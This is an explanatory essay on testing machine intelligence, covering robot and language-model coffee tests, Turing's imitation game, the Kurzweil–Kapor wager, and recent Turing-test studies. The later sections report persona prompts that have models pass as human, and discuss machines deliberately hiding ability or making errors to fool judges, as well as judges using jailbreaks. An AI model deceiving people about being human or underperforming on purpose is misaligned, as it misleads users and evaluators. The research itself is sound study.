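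The team has shown the robot doing two tasks in one laboratory kitchen it hadn't seen before. In the first, it gathered bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk and juice. In the second, a person asked for their forgotten medicine without saying where it was. The robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer, handed over the tablets and disposed of a carton.

Two successes in one kitchen are a small sample, and both were slow. The robot stands still while Astra plans its next step, and parts of the video run at 14 times normal speed. The robot's finger motors also overheat in prolonged use. Still, a general-purpose language model found objects and planned errands in an unfamiliar room without any training data from it.

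### A language model directing a person

One informal trial used a person in place of a robot. A Londoner asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, to guide them through making coffee in their own flat. They sent it photographs and followed its written instructions. Because a person did the physical work, the errors had to come from the model's perception, planning or communication.

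Among its many errors, the model mistook a blue thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee when the real coffee was in the next jar. It also never asked for wide shots of the whole kitchen. None of the photographs showed the flat's kettle, so the model chose to heat water in a saucepan. The first two errors were in perception and the third was in planning.

A reader of the transcript counted three mistakes that the model could not have recovered from without human help. The reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar house, which gives one such mistake per 2.3 minutes of human working time. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing $t$ minutes of such work without one is $e^{-t/2.3}$, which is 50% at 1.6 minutes and about 5% at seven.

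These numbers are very rough. The 1.6-minute figure is based on only three mistakes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about half a minute to eight minutes. This was one trial in one flat with a 2025 model, and the Londoner sometimes gave the model the benefit of the doubt. The trial had no human guide for comparison, and people find remote guidance hard too. A technician who supports industrial equipment once asked someone to check that all the cables were properly connected, and took 20 minutes to discover that one was missing.

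Other people have since tried the exercise in their own homes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in a smaller, tidier flat. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one arguable slip, though the kitchen was next to the entrance, so the model didn't have to search for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both newer than Sonnet 4.5, reportedly failed badly. One of them repeatedly told its helper to press a button that wasn't the power button, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken. The home and helper were different each time, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that the best language models can sometimes plan the kitchen part of the coffee test, and that newer ones can still fail it even when a person does the physical work.

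### Hand, camera or planner?

A robot may fail to make coffee because of its hand, its camera or its planner, and only a planner failure is clearly a failure of thinking. *π0.5* reports examples of all three. Some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open, its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the part that chose the next step was easily distracted.

Researchers can locate a fault in a system by replacing one part and keeping the rest. The π0.5 team did this by keeping the part of the network that controlled the robot's movements and changing who or what chose the steps. The robot did best when the network chose the steps itself, which was slightly surprising because one of the alternatives was a human expert. It did worst when GPT-4 chose them from a description of the task and a list of common steps.

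The human expert had general intelligence but still came second to a network trained for this robot. Choosing good steps must therefore depend partly on knowing what a particular robot does well, and GPT-4 may have done poorly as much because it lacked that knowledge as because it lacked intelligence. Newer language models may need less such knowledge. Berliner Zeitung also reports a test by the non-profit RoboCurve in which Astra, using two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. If the arms and the software around them were the same, the difference came from the models. On a trickier task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, and we can't tell from that number alone whether the model, the arms or the software was at fault.

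How a robot responds to a mistake is often more informative than the mistake itself. When HomeBody fails to grasp an object, it tries another grip or moves to a new position. If that doesn't work, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. An examiner who recorded these recoveries as well as the failures could more easily tell whether the problem was in the robot's grasping or its planning.

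### What simulated homes leave out

Simulation makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, because researchers can repeat exactly the same kitchen as often as they like. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform with 115 indoor scenes, ranging from modern flats to medieval castles, and an outdoor town. The platform can supply the true layout of a scene, which a researcher could give directly to the planner. If the planner still failed, the researcher could rule out the camera as the cause.

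Simulated household tests have grown longer and more varied. Sun and colleagues describe ALFRED, a benchmark with tasks such as rinsing a mug and placing it in a coffee maker, and BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 everyday activities. They point out that small early errors can grow until a long task fails. Even if errors didn't grow, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

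Most of what simulation leaves out is the difficulty of touching things. Sun and colleagues explain that the fastest simulators often simplify the physics of contact, while more faithful ones need much more computing power. VirtualHome, a simulator aimed at planning, represents household activities as programs, so a planner can succeed there without a hand having to grip a slippery mug. The omission matters less for getting around a house. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

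A simulated householder is also easier to deal with than a stranger. TongSIM's background characters act according to rules or a language model that their designers know, whereas the householder in the coffee test may mumble, point vaguely or change their mind about wanting milk.

Practice in simulation can still prepare a robot for real homes. Apple trained its HALO system in 1,000 virtual homes, and the Spider's Web article *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that the robot then succeeded 91% of the time when tested in real interiors it had never seen.

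## What does a long conversation with hostile judges measure?

A robot may fail a kitchen task because of its hand or camera rather than its intelligence. A conversational test rules out these causes because the machine only has to read and write. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wanted to separate intellectual from physical ability in this way. He did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, just as he would not penalise a person for losing a race against an aeroplane.

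### Turing's imitation game

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator has to work out from their typewritten answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. She can type that she is the woman, but this helps little because the man can type the same thing.

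Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. By this original standard, if interrogators confused the man and the woman in 40% of games, a machine would have to cause mistakes in about 40% of its games to do as well as the man. Later in the paper, a man plays against the machine, which is closer to the game most people now have in mind.

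Turing chose conversation because questions and answers can cover almost any field. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions, and Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral exam used to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet's author whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author says it wouldn't scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day". When the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one, the examiner brings up Christmas. Each follow-up depends on the previous answer, which isn't possible in a written exam with fixed questions.

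Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so a machine could fulfil the prediction even if interrogators did noticeably better than chance. Turing didn't offer the prediction as a pass mark, and he didn't specify how long the test should last or how expert the participants should be.

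### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake. The money will go to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Turing left details of his test open, so the two men had to write their own rules, which KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, appoints three judges and three human "foils". The judges must tell the foils apart from one computer, and must not know them, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, so a single trial takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. A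 full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews.

The foils must respond in as human a way as possible, and both they and the computer may invent their life histories. The rules also define a human as someone who has not enhanced their intelligence with a machine, whether an implant or an external computer. This 2002 definition now seems to stop a foil from asking a chatbot for help and a judge from running software that detects machine-written text.

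To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. It must also meet a second condition, based on the judges' rankings of the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). Its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. The computer can therefore pass even if one judge is certain that it is a machine.

Even a machine that imitates people perfectly could fail the ranking condition. If the judges can only rank the candidates at random, counting all the possible rankings gives the machine a 9 in 16 chance, about 56%, of meeting it. If each judge also calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, meeting the ranking condition guarantees meeting the other condition too, so the machine would fail about 44% of trials by chance. The general rules don't state how many trials it has to pass. Over three trials, it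 would have a 92% chance of passing at least one but only an 18% chance of passing them all, so the committee's choice of how many passes to require could decide the bet.

### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer without human experiences could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Such a judge may ask about anything in human experience, real or imagined, and may draw odd analogies between subjects. People have bodies, senses and feelings, and they talk about them all the time.

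Kapor also asked where the machine would get its knowledge. Kurzweil's plan relied partly on feeding it scanned books. Kapor answered that people learn mainly through experience and that much of what they know is tacit, meaning that nobody writes it down, so a machine could miss it however many books it read.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would have bodies too, in real or virtual reality, and could learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact online. On consciousness, he argued that the test measures performance, so a machine would need only the abilities that go with self-awareness, such as building a model of itself and its relations with others. He expected engineers to build such a machine by working out how the brain operates and copying its methods.

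Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor described anything much like a modern language model. Such models learn mostly from written text, the method Kapor expected to fail, and nobody had to reverse-engineer a brain to build them. If one passed under the wager's rules, Kurzweil would win the bet, but the result would not support his account of how machines would become able to pass. It would also mean that Kapor had underestimated how much tacit knowledge people leave in their writing.

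### Long, informed and adversarial

Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, later wrote a stricter definition, which is the basis of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Each adjective in the title addresses a way a weak machine could pass.

A test is *long* if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. Length matters because a program with no intelligence can fool people in a short conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one in the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist and was remarkably good at fooling people, though it had only about 200 lines of code. Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it searched for keywords and returned stock phrases. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, for example, it might return a question about what else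 came to mind when they thought of their father.

A test is *informed* if all the judges and confederates have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. Block points out that whether a program fools someone depends partly on how much that person knows about machines. Expert judges won't take fluent prose as a sign that the writer is human, and expert confederates know what machines do badly and can demonstrate it without being asked.

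The *adversarial* condition sets the judges and the confederates against the machine. Without it, judges might spend two hours on small talk. Confederates might answer lazily or pretend to be machines for fun, and either could make the real machine look good by comparison.

The definition of "long" could still cover a two-hour session that twelve judges share, with ten minutes each. The wager's rules prevent this by requiring that every judge get two hours with every candidate.

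| | Turing's game | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Barnett's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not fixed, though his forecast assumes five minutes | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | At least two consecutive hours |
| Judges | One interrogator, of no stated expertise | Three, whom a committee chooses | Experts on AI and its failures, in any number |
| Human participants | One, who tries to help the interrogator | Three, who respond in as human a way as possible | Experts, in any number, who try to prove they are human |
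| Standard | The interrogator is wrong as often as with a man and a woman | The machine convinces two of three judges and matches or beats two of three foils on median rank | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the confederates |

### How much exposure the pass rule allows

Barnett's pass rule is lenient for a test with such demanding conditions. If there are five confederates, 20 per cent is one, so a judge counts in the machine's favour if they rate it more human than just one of the five. The machine therefore passes if half the judges rank it above last place.

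Judges who guessed at random among the six candidates would put the machine last about 17% of the time. Under the rule, the machine still passes if judges put it last 50% of the time, even though that is three times the chance rate and good evidence that they can tell it from a human.

The leniency depends on how many confederates the organisers recruit, so their choice can influence the result. With one confederate, 20% rounds up to one person, so the machine has to seem more human than that person to half the judges, which is exactly what a perfect imitator would achieve on average. With five, a machine can pass even if experts expose it half the time.

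Because Barnett's rule is lenient, it seldom fails a perfect imitator by accident. With three judges and five confederates, a machine that nobody could tell from a person would pass about 93% of the time, compared with 56% in a single trial of the wager. But the rule also passes some imitators that are far from perfect. Recruiting more judges would reduce the role of luck without making the rule any stricter.

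Forecasters expected machines to pass both tests around the end of the decade. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, and by October 2025, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%. For the long, informed, adversarial test, 175 forecasters gave a central date of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. These figures are about a year old and predate the strongest current models. They also depend on events as well as abilities, since Barnett's question requires somebody to run the test and publish a credible report. A machine could therefore be good enough to pass for some time before the question resolves.

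### A machine that looks up its answers

Even a perfect conversation might not show intelligence. The philosopher Block imagines programmers who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, then load the list into a very simple machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

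This machine could respond sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every remark. If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who put the pun on the list. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person relaying them is good at chess.

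The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A two-hour test would contain 200 sentences, giving 10<sup>3000</sup> possible conversations.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to converse sensibly. His argument is strong against that claim. Some defenders might amend the definition so that a machine must produce its answers without searching through an explosively growing number of possibilities. Block replies that they would then be judging the machine partly by its inner workings, which is what he wanted them to admit.

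An examiner can, however, treat a pass as evidence of intelligence without defining intelligence as conversation. The size of the list then matters a great deal. If a complete list can't exist, a machine that passes in the real world must be using some other method, and the question is whether that method is general.

Block also suggests a more practical cheat. People in long tests get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by with a much smaller store of replies and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. Whether this would work depends mostly on the conditions of the test. The machine would have an easier job against bored confederates than against ones trying to prove their humanity. A hostile judge can also invent a story on the spot, wait an hour and ask how it would have ended if one character had known what another did. No prepared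 reply would fit, and changing the subject would look suspicious.

### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

The cognitive scientist Robert French had nearly the opposite worry. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent. But he thought only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so the test would fail every other kind of intelligence.

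He illustrates this with an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on their radar screens. The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, so it detects only flight that resembles a seagull's.

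French would have the judge in a Turing test expose the machine with "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The judge first collects answers from a group of ordinary people, then puts the same questions to both candidates and sees whose answers are closer to the group's average. She might ask how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expects most people to find the cereal name awful and the bear's name rather sweet, because of the words each name faintly calls to mind. She might also ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places, which would make sense to anyone who has played in a pile of leaves, even though no dictionary entry for "leaves" mentions hiding.

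French thinks banning such questions wouldn't help, because ordinary questions about jokes, poetry or advertising slogans draw on the same associations. A judge who wants to test a broad range of knowledge can't avoid those associations.

Peter Turney disputed the claim that a machine would need human experience to answer French's questions. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he argued that a computer without a body could answer them using statistics from a large collection of text. His program counted how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages. If people write about children hiding in leaves, a program can find that association in the text without any experience of leaves.

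French and a colleague replied in *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* (2001) that Turney's program failed on even simple examples because it ignored context and how the words in a question were related. They added that a clever interrogator could still unmask a program that answered many subcognitive questions correctly. Their criticism of the program doesn't carry over easily to modern language models, which use a great deal of context. A judge could now test French's original claim by putting his rating games to a model that has learned mainly from text. If the model's answers were as close to the human average as a real person's, that would be strong evidence against the idea that one has to live a human life to give them.

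The seagull objection would still hold after that result. A machine could learn almost anything and still fail because it gave odd ratings to cereal names. French concedes that failing proves nothing either way. A test that wrongly fails many intelligent machines can't show that AGI is absent, however often machines fail it. French suggests that a theory of general intelligence should focus instead on abilities such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment.

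### Pretending to be worse

Turing anticipated Legg and Hutter's complaint that a machine must fake human weaknesses to pass. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent takes about 30 seconds to answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing didn't point out the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

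Turing admitted that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine. A man who tried to pass as a computer would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well despite the handicap. His answer defends treating a pass as a sign of intelligence, but doesn't address the case of a capable machine that fails.

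As machines have become more capable, passing as human has required them to hide more of what they can do. An expert judge could ask for a translation into six languages and a proof of an obscure theorem, and become suspicious if both arrived. The machine would have to judge what an ordinary person knows, how long they take to answer and what mistakes they make, and imitate this for two hours. Kurzweil similarly thought an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human, because defending an invented life story is harder than telling a true one.

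Pretending to be human throughout a long conversation takes ability, including memory, planning and a good model of what other people expect. But a developer preparing for the test would have reason to spend time inventing a plausible childhood for the machine, and that time could have gone into making it more capable.

Examiners could instead let the machine admit what it is and ask the judges only whether it is as intelligent as an average person. Block objects that this is circular as a definition, because it explains intelligence in terms of judgements about intelligence. That matters less if the examiner wants evidence of intelligence rather than a definition. Judges may also mark a machine down for thinking in an unfamiliar style. This prejudice would probably get worse, because judges who know which candidate is the machine can't unknowingly prefer its answers.

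### Talking about the coffee

Turing let the witnesses brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator could not demand a practical demonstration. A judge can therefore ask how to make coffee but can't ask the machine to make it. The machine might correctly explain that a percolator won't work without its top, which would show some grasp of the physics but not the ability to look around a stranger's kitchen and notice that the top was missing.

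The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought Turing's test left out too much. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he called it a "pen-pal" test because it covers only language, and proposed a Total Turing Test in which the machine must also match everything people can do with their bodies. He wanted the machine to be able to pick out the objects its words refer to. He didn't claim that passing even the Total Turing Test would prove that a machine has a mind.

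French disagreed in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), arguing that the typed version was already so hard that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human could pass it, so adding robotics would be pointless. If he was right, a judge could learn about a candidate's body from typed answers, because nothing without human experience of the world could pass. But if a machine that had learned from text alone could pass, the judge would learn little about what it could do in a kitchen, and French's reason for leaving out the physical tasks would no longer hold.

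## What happened when machines took conversational tests?

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a computer program that played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, had become the first to pass the Turing test. The test took place at the Royal Society in London. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 judges each spent five minutes typing to Goostman and a human at the same time, and 33% of them (ten judges) took Goostman for a human. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30%, so Goostman would have failed if one of those ten had decided differently.

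*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) objects that the organisers turned Turing's forecast about five-minute conversations into a pass mark. The character also made the judges' job harder. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but nobody would expect someone his age to know everything. Judges could excuse his strange English because it was his second language. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the character was a way to mask odd responses. According to Press and Appearances, neither Kurzweil nor Kapor thought the result settled their bet, and Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims.

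### GPT-4.5 against real people

Language models have since done much better than Goostman under stricter conditions. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge used a split screen to question a human confederate and a machine for up to five minutes. The judge then had to say which was human, say how confident they were and explain their choice. Everyone played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a confederate.

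The main candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen gave each model one of two prompts. The basic prompt told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and supplied the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and uses slang. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints this prompt, which also told the model to keep most replies under five words, never end a sentence with a full stop and not try very hard to convince anyone. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

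The study included ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, as a check on the judges. If judges couldn't tell ELIZA from a human, their failure to detect a better machine would mean little. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| Machine | Prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
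| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have picked it about 50% of the time. They did notice a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

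Discussing an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) had argued in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform humans at this game, and that if one does, the experiment went wrong. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how humans write, and a machine may fit that idea better than many humans. They add that the human confederates might have done equally well if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too. This explanation is plausible, but it means the 73% shows how well GPT-4.5 met people's expectations, which isn't quite the same as how closely it resembled a person.

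*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes some of the judges' reasons. One judge was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human, because it had "human vibes" while the real human had "human imitation vibes". Another chose ELIZA with the same confidence, because the real human was so hostile that the judge hoped no human would act that way.

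Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges did not identify the human significantly more often than chance. This rule is easier to satisfy in a small experiment. At the usual 5% level, a machine would need to fool 11 of 30 judges (37%), but 136 of 300 (45%). This is less of a concern for the five-minute experiments, because they included 1,023 games and ELIZA clearly failed. It is more of a concern for *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three. The judges who decided were right 52% of the time, but with so few games their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

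In the 15-minute experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B both passed. LLaMa's results in the short and long games are fairly comparable because the persona prompt and the source of the judges stayed the same. It won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones, while ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could easily be due to chance, but both are in the direction we would expect if the extra time helped the judges.

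### What the judges asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk. In 61% of the five-minute games, they asked about everyday activities or personal details, and in half of the games they asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences. They asked outright whether the candidate was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

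Questions about human experience were among the least effective, although Kapor had expected it to be the machine's weak point. Jones and Bergen suggest that people have written so much about being in love, or feeling the wind on their faces, that a model can easily imitate such accounts. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may already have been better judges.

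Judges most often based their verdicts on writing style (27%) and conversational flow (23%). They were more often right when they went by how directly a candidate handled questions, or by gaps in its knowledge. Some correctly picked out the human because the person made a mistake or lacked knowledge that any AI should have. Turing was therefore right that a machine would do better at the game by hiding some of its ability.

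Some judges also took ELIZA for a human because it was a bad chatbot. They thought a modern AI would not be so sarcastic or rude. A 60-year-old program with no understanding of the conversation could benefit because the judges expected a machine to be a polite assistant, an expectation that will presumably change as machines do.

### A test without a time limit

In an experiment first published in 2025, Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators each questioned the model and a human at the same time, for as long as they liked. All but one identified the model.

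The researchers also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, the standard Turing originally set for the machine. The men fooled 21 of 37 interrogators (57%), while GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of that standard, fooling one of 37 (3%).

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models may have passed in other studies because the time limits were short. Their figures give this only limited support. Half of the interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo finished within about 12 minutes, less than the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed, and longer games didn't produce significantly more accurate verdicts. But interrogators could stop when they felt sure, so the longest games may have been the hardest to judge, which would hide any benefit of extra time. People with no deadline may also ask more ambitious questions from the start.

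The prompts may matter just as much. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at their university, make frequent grammatical errors, and answer in formal language of no more than two sentences. Formal language is an odd choice for a student in a chat, and it isn't much like the slangy fragments that Jones and Bergen asked for. The models also differed. GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4-Turbo, did badly in San Diego when it had no persona.

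The New Zealand judges may have worked under better conditions. They came in person, practised with the chat software and played only once, while Jones and Bergen's five-minute participants played eight rounds online and kept switching roles. Jones and Bergen's judges identified ELIZA in only 77% of five-minute games, yet the New Zealand judges identified a far more capable program in 97%. Part of this gap exists because some people thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI, but part of it is probably because Jones and Bergen's judges made less effort.

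Rahimov and colleagues tested how conditions affect the results by giving the same model two kinds of test. They used a very small Llama model with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with 405 billion in Jones and Bergen's LLaMa. In the simple test, a judge talked for two minutes to one partner, who was always the AI. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with an AI and a human, and the judge and the human partner both earned a bonus if the judge was right. A short quiz also screened out people who hadn't paid attention to the instructions.

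| Prompt | Correct verdicts, simple test | Correct verdicts, enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68% | 93% |
| Persona | 44% | 71% |

The enhanced test was clearly harder for the machine, although each percentage comes from only 29 to 41 judges. Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, format and incentives together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The simple test also measures something slightly different, since a judge who called everybody a machine would have been right every time. In both tests, though, the persona lowered judges' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and a tiny model fooled 29% of judges even when they could earn a bonus.

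This means we can't directly compare the San Diego and New Zealand results. A fair comparison would require running GPT-4-Turbo with the slangy persona, or GPT-4.5 with the formal one, while keeping the judges and the time the same.

### Clues that people missed

Jones and Bergen's judges could have failed because the conversations contained no clues that would distinguish a model from a person, or because the judges missed those clues. To investigate, Hager and colleagues took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and had software decide which conversation in each pair contained the human confederate. The original judges had identified the human in 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, did so in 77.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, did so in 89.4%.

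The conversations therefore contained clues, but many may have been ones that people don't naturally notice. Hager and colleagues class GPTZero among the detectors that measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Text made up mostly of likely words probably came from a model, but a judge can't calculate those likelihoods in their head.

The average for human judges also combines 68.5% accuracy when the machine had no persona with 39.9% when it had one. Personas lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy too, from 95.8% to 59.0%, which is not much better than guessing. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, but it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

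Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they judged, so their training data may have included text by those models. They might score lower at judging systems of their own generation.

Speech seems to give people more evidence for telling humans from machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Human judges were right 72.8% of the time, while the best of nine AI judges was right 62.8% of the time. In text conversations, the best AI judges had been more accurate than the humans.

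None of this shows that GPT-4.5 lacked intelligence. A machine could prefer predictable words and still be able to learn anything. Even if a judge with GPTZero exposed every language model for the next ten years, the test would be like French's radar screen, which separates seagulls from everything else that flies. But the detector does undermine the claim that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from a person, because the judges who couldn't tell the difference had only five minutes and no software.

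### Is a persona prompt gaming?

Whether a persona prompt counts as gaming the test depends on which ability the test is meant to show. If the test is about passing as human, adopting a character and staying in it is the task. Jones and Bergen make a similar argument. They point out that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that a language model without any would lose immediately by admitting it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would make the prompt unnecessary.

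They also argue that tricks alone can't explain success in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual human about half the time. This is less convincing. The typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, so a judge saw about four replies from each candidate. If most of the machine's replies had fewer than five words, the judge had perhaps 20 words to go on. A judge with nothing to go on has to guess, and guessing alone would give the machine a score of 50%. The remaining 23 percentage points of GPT-4.5's score need some other explanation, such as how well it matched what judges expected of a human.

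If the test is supposed to reveal general intelligence, the persona looks much more like gaming it. Jones and Bergen's character doesn't know much about the world and doesn't pretend to, which gives it the same excuse that Goostman had. Temtsin and colleagues make this comparison using a prompt from an earlier Jones and Bergen experiment, which described a character who was young, sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths. Such instructions excuse a model from trying to learn or reason without making it any better at either.

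The San Diego researchers also contributed to the result, because they had worked out how a model could appear human and written that into the prompt before the games began. With the basic prompt, which still instructed it to pass as human, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but are perhaps less able to work out what that takes. Hall wanted the coffee test to require this ability, so that a robot would have to find the problems as well as solve them.

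An experimenter could let the model write its own persona after some practice games, telling it after each one whether it had fooled the judge. If the model then won half of its games, that would be better evidence of intelligence than the same score with a prompt somebody else had chosen. A character who knows little and says little would still be hard to examine, though a minimum length for replies might help.

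### Longer conversations and expert judges

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published results from the kind of test Metaculus asks about, a two-hour adversarial Turing test with expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues report that the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ended in 2019, used conversations of five to 25 minutes, and that no chatbot ever won its medal for fooling half the judges in a three-party test. Jones and Bergen mention tests of an hour or longer, and tests with experts in AI or psychology, as future work.

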